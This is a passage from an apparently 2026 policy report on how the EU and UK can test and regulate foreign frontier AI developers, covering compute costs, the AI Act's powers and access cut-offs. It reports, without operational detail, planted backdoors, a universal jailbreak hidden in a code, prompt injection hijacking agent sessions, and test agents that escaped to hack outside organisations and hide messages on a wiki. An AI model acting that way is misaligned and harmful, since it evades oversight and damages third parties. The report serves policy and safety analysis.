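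Researchers also train models with deliberate flaws, such as a habit of inserting security holes into code when a certain word appears, and check whether other people can find the flaws without being told about them. If a detection method misses these planted flaws, it provides little assurance that it would catch unknown ones. Adding a flaw to an existing model takes little compute, but studying how flaws arise during training may require building several models from scratch.

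The table estimates the cost of these kinds of work, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation and €2.50 per chip-hour, the price EuroHPC uses in its gigafactory tender.

| Work | Assumed scale | Approximate cost | Who supplies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt on Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | $168 | The developer, over a network |
| Search for a rare behaviour | 30,000 runs at that price | $5 million | The developer, over a network |
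| Adding a flaw to an open-weight model | 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 290 chip-hours, €700 | Anyone can download it |
| Interpretability tools for a small model | 15% of the compute for Gemma 2 9B | 45,000 chip-hours, €110,000 | Anyone can download it |
| Small test model built from scratch | 9 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 150,000 chip-hours, €380,000 | The tester |
| Interpretability tools for a frontier model | 15% of 10^26 operations | 10 million chip-hours, €26 million | The developer would have to share the weights |

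The last row assumes that the 15% ratio holds for much larger models, which nobody outside the companies can check. If it does, the work would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly three months. Public compute would make a real difference here, but governments lack the model access this work requires. No frontier developer is known to have given a public body the weights of a leading closed model for this kind of study. OpenAI did put a reasoning model on a secure supercomputer at Los Alamos in 2025, so a transfer is possible when the company trusts the site and wants the customer.

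#### Open-weight models

An evaluator can do all of this with an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Joint Research Centre has been testing these models on its own secure computers. The Centre has not asked the developers for special access or licences, so they can't cut off its access.

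Testing a frontier model takes modest hardware. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could run it. The EU already has far more than that, but it has fewer people to design the tests. A Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the centre's study. Its tests also come after release, too late to keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

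### What developers changed after public tests

The best evidence that public testing changes practice comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both described fixing flaws that government testers had found. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Its testers combined these with instructions that hijacked the AI and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI had first thought its other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

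AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and details of its safety monitor's reasoning. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its software, how it enforces its rules, and the classifiers that flag dangerous requests.

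Anthropic gave both governments early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any dangerous question. It hid harmful requests in a code. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards in response, because patching that one method would have left similar ones open.

These changes meet the test of leverage in one sense, because the companies would probably have left the flaws in place for longer if the testers hadn't found them. But the companies had invited the testers in, and the fixes protected their own products and reputations. The accounts also come from the companies, which choose what to publish, and no account describes a fix that a company resisted.

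Success in all of these cases depended on skill and access. The ChatGPT Agent attack required someone to see how an ordinary software flaw and an AI weakness could be combined. More chips would have helped only with running and refining the attacks.

The American government has also altered releases, but with other powers. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Washington lifted its restrictions on Mythos after Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the administration, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. Even so, no American company can lightly ignore a government that can restrict its exports. No developer is known to have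 delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI's findings.

AISI's results may do more to change what defenders do. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI had already rated the model's cyber risk "Critical", its highest level, and AISI said its findings supported that rating. Independent confirmation helps officials decide how far to trust a company, even if the company does not change its behaviour.

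### When a developer or its government withdraws access

Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and in September 2026 Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

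The reason, which emerged two weeks later, was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and justified the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". The request also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

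AISI had the same staff, record and machines as in the summer, but it did not test Mythos 5.1. In the same month, ENISA, which had waited months for Mythos, was testing Mythos 5. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in the UK feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. This makes American approval look more important in the spring comparison, and AISI's reputation somewhat less important.

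The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By December AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so OpenAI at least was cooperating closely. The interruption lasted about a month, which is a long time to be without access when developers release new models every few weeks.

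Supporters of binding law argue that a legal right of access would have prevented this. It would help, because a developer that had to give AISI access as a condition of selling in the UK would have a good reason to refuse the White House, or at least to bargain with it. But a right that applies to products on the market may not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Commission guidelines narrow this gap slightly, because a model that a company uses only internally still counts as being on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

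A legal right also can't force a company to be helpful. In its work with OpenAI, AISI relied on frequent contact with engineers and on internal material that few laws would list. A developer that resented a demand could supply the minimum and leave the testers to work out the rest. The strongest position would combine AISI's staff and contacts with the AI Office's powers, but neither the UK nor the EU has both.

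Owning more compute would not have helped AISI in September, because a supercomputer can't run a closed model without its weights, and AISI could not have reconstructed Mythos 5.1 from the outside.

### The EU's testing capacity and the proposals to expand it

By October ENISA had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is less clear whether the AI Office, which holds the legal powers, has similar access. Regnier named the office in May as one of several possible recipients of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Schaefer said OpenAI was already sharing the model with it. There is no public account of the office testing a frontier model itself or using its new powers to demand access to one.

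ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are also building a testing platform, due by the end of 2026. Energy companies, banks and hospitals will use it to try AI tools on mock networks, which should help them choose and use those tools safely. The platform won't show the AI Office whether a developer has tested a model properly. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told Parliament in July that the cybersecurity plan behind the platform also contains a "blueprint" for organising access to models.

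In October, Hungary proposed going much further in a discussion paper that called for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the experts would join developers' work while a model was still being developed and tested. They would assess its risks and could slow or stop the project if they judged it too dangerous. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that companies' voluntary pledges were not enough.

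A tester who sees a model a week before launch has little time to find anything, and the company has a strong reason to release on schedule. The plan would solve this problem and also cover models that developers use internally and never sell. The public team would need almost no compute of its own because it would use the developer's.

Placing five experts at each of seven developers would take 35 people, about as many as the AI Office's whole evaluation unit. Most of these companies develop their models in the United States, where EU officials have no authority, and the White House objected in September even to a close ally testing finished models. The EU's power to stop a project would therefore depend on either American consent or what the EU could do to the developer's European business.

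Some developers may accept part of the idea. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, days after it had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Martino Lena uses the two decisions to argue that safety shouldn't depend on a company's good intentions. She thinks that access alone won't be enough, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and that each company explain its choice at each point. Officials could then compare companies, and this would need hardly any computing power.

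In September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A joint body could pool scarce testers and would be harder for a single government to shut out. It would still need the United States to cooperate, and the American testing body, CAISI, is unsettled. It had no head in early November, just as the White House was drawing it closer, according to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026).

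## Whether a jurisdiction without frontier developers can enforce safety rules

Hungary's inspection team and the joint oversight body are still proposals, but the EU's AI Act already binds foreign developers. The EU passed it without having a leading frontier developer of its own, so its leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic comes mainly from their wish to sell to Europeans.

### How a large market can export its rules

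Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to change business practice abroad by regulating its own market. Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

EU rules can spread abroad in two ways, known as the de facto and de jure Brussels effects. In the de facto effect, a company designs a product to meet EU rules and sells the same product elsewhere because keeping two versions would cost more. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt similar laws. They may admire the EU's law, want smoother trade with Europe, or notice that their own companies already comply, which makes the law easier to adopt.

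The de facto form is most likely under five conditions. The market has to be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, and the regulator has to be able to write and enforce them well. Customers have to keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or worse. Making a separate European version has to cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

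The EU has about 450 million people and some of the strictest rules on severe AI risks, so it meets the first two conditions fairly well. Its capacity is more doubtful, since only about 40 of the AI Office's staff work on AI safety. Customer loyalty varies, since a business that has built its software around one model may accept a higher price, while a consumer can switch chatbots in minutes.

Whether a separate European version is worthwhile depends on the safety practice. A developer usually trains one model and serves it worldwide, so it can't sensibly test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, or protect the weights from theft, for Europe alone. The test results apply everywhere, and securing the weights protects people in every country. The developer can easily vary filters and release dates, though, because a hosted service can apply different settings depending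 on the customer's location.

Many severe risks cross borders. If a developer withholds a dangerous model from Europe but sells it elsewhere, a criminal abroad can still use it to attack a European hospital. Unlike a privacy law, which can succeed by protecting Europeans alone, a law against severe risks often has to change what the developer does worldwide.

Evidence for the de jure form is mixed. South Korea and California have both passed laws on frontier models since the EU adopted the AI Act, but that doesn't show they copied it. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both build on safety frameworks that developers had already started publishing, so some of the ideas came from the companies.

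### Why officials might not use the law

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that officials would act against a company whose models their economy needs.

The regulator knows less than the developer. Developers design many of the tests, decide which results to publish and employ most of the people who have trained a frontier model. An official in Brussels may be unable to tell whether a developer has been negligent or has used the best safeguard available. A badly chosen demand could take up a developer's time without improving safety.

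Officials also have more to lose as models improve. Once European banks use an American model to find security holes before criminals do, losing access to it would be dangerous as well as expensive. Officials can foresee this, so the developer doesn't need to threaten to leave.

The cost of leaving a market, m in the compliance model, restrains a developer but not its home government, which may force the developer out even if it wants to stay. In June, the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models regardless of how much the company would lose in sales. It can also answer a European fine with tariffs or limits on chip exports.

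If the sceptics are right, the EU would still collect signatures and documents, but its officials would never risk a confrontation.

### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's code of practice offers developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported in August of that year that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

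Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest of the code as "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it restricted innovation. The list includes no Chinese developers. Of the five developers with the most compute, only Meta did not sign the safety chapter.

Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. They have to prove compliance another way, without the legal certainty that signatories get, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* explains.

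xAI's choice suggests that it found the safety duties easier to accept than the copyright ones. This fits the sceptics' view that developers agree to rules that ask for little beyond what they already do. Meta's refusal is weak evidence against the EU's influence, because Meta stayed in the European market and remained subject to the same law.

### What happened to the safety frameworks

Signing would matter more if developers had then strengthened their safety frameworks, which explain how they will test for and respond to severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers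 could have promised much more without inventing anything new. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written.

Later revisions brought no clear improvement. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. For example, Google DeepMind had defined a danger threshold partly by a doubling of 2020–2024 rates of progress, but the new version mentions only "historical rates", which is harder to check.

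The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up just under half of all material changes once the new ones are counted. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person repeated it independently, though results from other models showed the same overall direction.

Signatories did not clearly outperform Meta, which did not sign the code. In its 2026 revision, Meta strengthened 13 existing commitments, weakened or removed 11, and added 57, more than any other developer. Anthropic, which signed the whole code, strengthened 4 commitments in its 2026 revision, added 26, and weakened, removed or relocated 56. Meta did start with fewer commitments, so it had more room to add them.

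Legislation may even discourage developers from making generous promises. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to delete commitments that might be hard to keep. Some commitments survive in other documents, though. Anthropic moved its promises on security audits into a separate compliance framework whose wording closely follows Californian law.

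The EU code gives the AI Office a useful new right to receive each signatory's updated framework within five business days, with an explanation of how and why it changed. Developers' explanations failed to fully identify 64% of material changes, so Zhu recommends that developers also list every such change. Officials could compare the versions on an ordinary laptop.

### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

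Developers have often treated Europe differently from other markets.

| Product | What happened | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 | Data protection and children's access |
| Google's Bard chatbot | It reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most of the world | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence | It reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after American ones | Competition rules for large platforms |
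| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | The licence excluded developers based in the EU from September 2024 | Uncertainty about EU rules, especially on data |

The Italian case shows that a country without a frontier developer can change a foreign developer's behavior. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored service there after adding an age check for Italy, clearer privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. Three days before service resumed, it gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. This was probably a small Brussels effect, in which regulation in one jurisdiction changes a product everywhere.

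Italy got OpenAI to make changes because it had a law, a regulator willing to use it, and customers OpenAI wanted back, even though it had no supercomputer that OpenAI needed and no comparable model to offer its citizens. But the changes cost OpenAI little and concerned privacy and children, so the case is weaker evidence about whether a jurisdiction could enforce a demand that could delay a model's release worldwide.

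Meta could leave easily because it gave the Llama models away, so excluding European developers cost it little in direct sales. Companies that charge for their models had more reason to come back, and the delays to ChatGPT, Bard and Apple Intelligence all ended. None of the four companies said it withheld a product mainly because of a duty to test for severe risks.

### Trade pressure and the simplification law

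The American government has tried to deter the EU from enforcing its digital laws. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in advertising technology, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under separate rules for online platforms. The US Trade Representative then threatened to restrict European service companies, and named the AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform rules, from entering the United States.

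The Commission still enforced the law after these threats, fining X three months after Trump's threat over Google. The threats may have made enforcement slower or more lenient in ways that are hard to detect. By naming Mistral, Washington also showed that a European AI developer can become a target in a trade dispute.

The EU did retreat on other parts of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a simplification law adopted in 2026, postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the duties on general-purpose models already applied.

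Pressure to delay came from European companies as well as from the United States. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of these companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models. They got a delay for the high-risk rules, which affect many European businesses, but not for the rules on frontier models. A regulator motivated mainly by fear of American developers would probably have delayed the frontier rules instead.

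### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has so far used the mildest of its powers.

| Power under the AI Act | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | Requests to more than 30 providers in August; requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92) | None |
| Order safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | None, though the Commission raised the possibility publicly |
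| Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | None |

A company can be fined for refusing an information request even if its model is safe, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine. During the dialogue that normally precedes an order, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

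The requests of 24 August covered safety and security in one strand and copyright and transparency in another. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties, according to Mätzler. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request that month.

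The AI Office can partly make up for its limited knowledge with outside help. It has a panel of 60 independent experts, including people who test frontier models professionally. The panel met on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee with internal documents could reveal a breach that months of testing would miss.

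#### The escaped agents

The first hard case concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In similar incidents, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that Irregular, a company it had hired to help with testing, had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests, and later identified a fourth.

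Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the Office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On security, it wanted to know whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

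The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be about five months after the companies disclosed the incidents, which is long enough for developers to release several new models but still fast by European standards. The Commission took two years to go from opening its case against X to fining the company.

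#### Whether the Act covers them

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The escapes happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as a test of how far the law reaches. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test.

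A Commission official replied that the Office would not police testing itself, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption is broad, but it excludes testing in real-world conditions. A court might decide that an accidental escape created such conditions, although the drafters had planned trials in mind. The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could therefore argue that the companies managed those risks badly, without showing that the escaped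 agents were products on the market. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is considering a similar argument about risk assessment.

If Scannell is right, the EU can act on any developer's dangerous model only after the developer offers it to Europeans, even if the model has already harmed them. The EU could amend the law, but that would probably take years.

#### What the developers have changed

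Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity testing after adding safeguards, according to PYMNTS. This is a real change in safety practice, but nothing links it to the AI Office. Anthropic had its own reasons to avoid another embarrassment, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was also seeking documents from both companies.

The EU more plausibly influenced OpenAI's incident reporting. In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report after its agents used a small German-language wiki as a message board. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI would have had much less reason to file one without that duty. But the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The law probably led OpenAI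 to file the report, perhaps late, but it isn't known to have led to a new safeguard or a delayed release.

### A fine compared with a market

Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes detailed accounts, which help in estimating how large the sums could be. The table applies the compliance model to one year in which the AI Office requires a safety practice for Google's Gemini models that Google would not otherwise adopt. Several inputs are guesses because Alphabet doesn't publish Gemini's revenue or the cost of complying with the AI Act.

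| Quantity | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's worldwide revenue | $400 billion | 2025 accounts, rounded |
| Largest possible fine | $12 billion | 3% of that revenue |
| Revenue from the EU | $80 billion | Assumed 20%; Europe, the Middle East and Africa together provided 29% in 2024 |
| EU revenue lost if Gemini leaves | $4 billion | Assumed 5% of EU revenue |
| Cost of leaving (m) | $1.3 billion | Assumed profit of one-third, close to Alphabet's overall margin |
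| Cost of complying (c) | $0.4 billion | Assumed 200 staff at $1 million each, $100 million of compute and a one-month delay in the EU |

Complying costs less than a third as much as leaving, so Google would stay. With the largest fine, it would comply if the chance of detection were above

$0.4 billion ÷ $12 billion ≈ 3%

The Commission seldom fines a company as much as the law allows. Its €2.95 billion fine in the advertising case was about 1% of Alphabet's revenue, and competition law allows 10%. A fine at a tenth of the AI Act's limit would be $1.2 billion, and Google would comply only if the chance of detection were above

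$0.4 billion ÷ $1.2 billion ≈ 33%

The AI Office could strengthen the threat by ordering Gemini off the market. Keeping it off for a year would add $1.3 billion to the penalty and lower the chance of detection needed to deter a violation to about 16%.

The result changes if the safety practice delays the model everywhere. If Gemini provides 5% of Alphabet's revenue worldwide at the same profit margin, each month of delay costs about $560 million. Staff and compute cost another $300 million, so a three-month delay would cost about $2 billion in total. Google would then do better to withdraw Gemini from the EU or risk the $1.2 billion fine. On these assumptions, Europe could get better testing and security worldwide, but not a worldwide delay of more than about two months.

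This example probably understates the cost of leaving, because Google uses Gemini in its search engine, and a worse search engine could lose advertising revenue. If a developer that sells only AI earned 20% of its revenue in the EU and kept 40% of that after the cost of serving customers, leaving would cost it 8% of its total revenue every year, while the largest fine would be 3%. For such a company, the EU's power to withdraw a model from the market is a bigger threat than the fine.

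### Where public compute comes in

In this example, public compute could help mainly by making detection more likely. With a fine of $1.2 billion, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 40% would change Google's decision.

The summer's incidents suggest that documents would raise it more than chips would. The agents escaped inside the companies' own test systems, where no public supercomputer could have observed them. Even a full search of Anthropic's records would need little computing power. Suppose each of the 141,000 records contains 100,000 tokens, and officials use an AI model with 40 billion active parameters to read them. Reading takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the search would take

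141,000 × 100,000 × 2 × (40 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 operations

An H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in about 780 hours, which would cost roughly €2,000 at the price EuroHPC uses in its tender. The difficult parts would be obtaining the records and having experts check what the model flagged. The AI Office can already demand records from companies, and the Act lets it bring in independent experts to evaluate a model.

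Owning computers has strengthened the EU's position in one area. The Joint Research Centre has tested Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, which lets the Commission gather evidence about developers that have not signed the code and might not cooperate. No known enforcement case relies on those tests yet, and rented servers might do the same job if they were secure enough.

As in the Gulf, buying more American chips can give Washington another way to apply pressure. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. The same statement committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a label the US government has often applied to European digital rules. There is no sign that the chip deal weakened the AI Act's duties on frontier developers, and the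 Commission began enforcing them a year later.

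## Public compute as a fallback when foreign models or chips are withheld

The AI Office can order a model off the European market, but officials may hesitate to do so if Europeans have nothing to replace it with. Some supporters of public compute argue that a fallback would remove this fear. In the compliance model, a government enforces a rule when

B > p × (L − F)

where B is the harm that enforcement avoids, p the chance of losing the model, L the model's value and F the fallback's. A public supercomputer raises F if it can run a good substitute.

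A developer might withdraw its model from foreign users, or its home government might force it to. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, describes two earlier cases in which foreigners lost access to other American software. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the US imposed sanctions on him in 2025. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from a frontier model, including users in its closest allies.

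### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

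On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

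The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The order's legal basis was uncertain. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no code or technology changed hands, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American customer with staff in Canada sued. A court may need months to overturn a legally doubtful order that can take effect within hours.

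On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

#### What Anthropic changed

During those 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

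This is stronger evidence of leverage than the fixes that followed public testing in 2025, because Anthropic objected to the order and was losing business while it lasted. The safety gain may have been small. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, though the company had an interest in making the problem seem minor. The government's power came from its legal authority over an American company, so it did not need to offer Anthropic computing time, and Anthropic ended up offering some to the government.

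### How other governments responded

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, but the White House reportedly told it there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*), then held talks with the White House (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). ENISA, which Anthropic had just invited to use Mythos, had to wait until September.

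France came closest to announcing a substitute. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the civil service would roll out a tool based on Mistral's models (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). Mistral's models were well behind Anthropic's, so the tool could help draft letters but could not match Mythos at finding security holes.

Other politicians wanted to share computing power. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already proposed that "middle powers" such as Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea pool their resources. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for a similar consortium. The disruption ended before anybody could have built one. No government is known to have moved its users to an open-weight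 model on a public supercomputer.

Most users didn't need a fallback for the withheld Anthropic models. Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, points out in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and could do most of the same work about as well. Shamir makes an exception for some cyberdefence. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, had argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because of the cyber risks, but Shamir replies that defenders need them to find weaknesses before attackers do.

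The June order was a mild test of losing access to foreign models. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, although a British member of parliament said that hospitals had suddenly lost it. A longer order covering every American developer would have been far more damaging.

The order also provides some evidence that a government doesn't need a fallback before it will enforce its rules. The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August, seven weeks after the US had shown it could cut Europe off, and later sent Anthropic a formal request for documents. Europe had no equal substitute for Anthropic's best models at the time. But a request for documents is unlikely to provoke a withdrawal, so a large fine or a recall would be a better test.

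### Running an open-weight model

A country can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines as a fallback, without having to train one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that the developer can't change or withdraw a model once someone else is running it. For example, an American order to a developer would not shut down a copy running in Germany.

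The best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each major model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

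The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for an earlier version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier.

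A lag of a few months can matter a great deal to someone defending a power grid, though it matters little to a ministry that wants to summarise reports. Between the summer and November, OpenAI's models went from never breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network to doing so every time. A defender with an open-weight model might miss weaknesses that an attacker with a newer closed model could find.

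Raschka's dates also show that a country losing every American model on 12 June would have waited almost five months for a downloadable model to catch up with Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first of the open-weight models he names to pass Fable 5's score, and Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

#### Depending on Chinese developers

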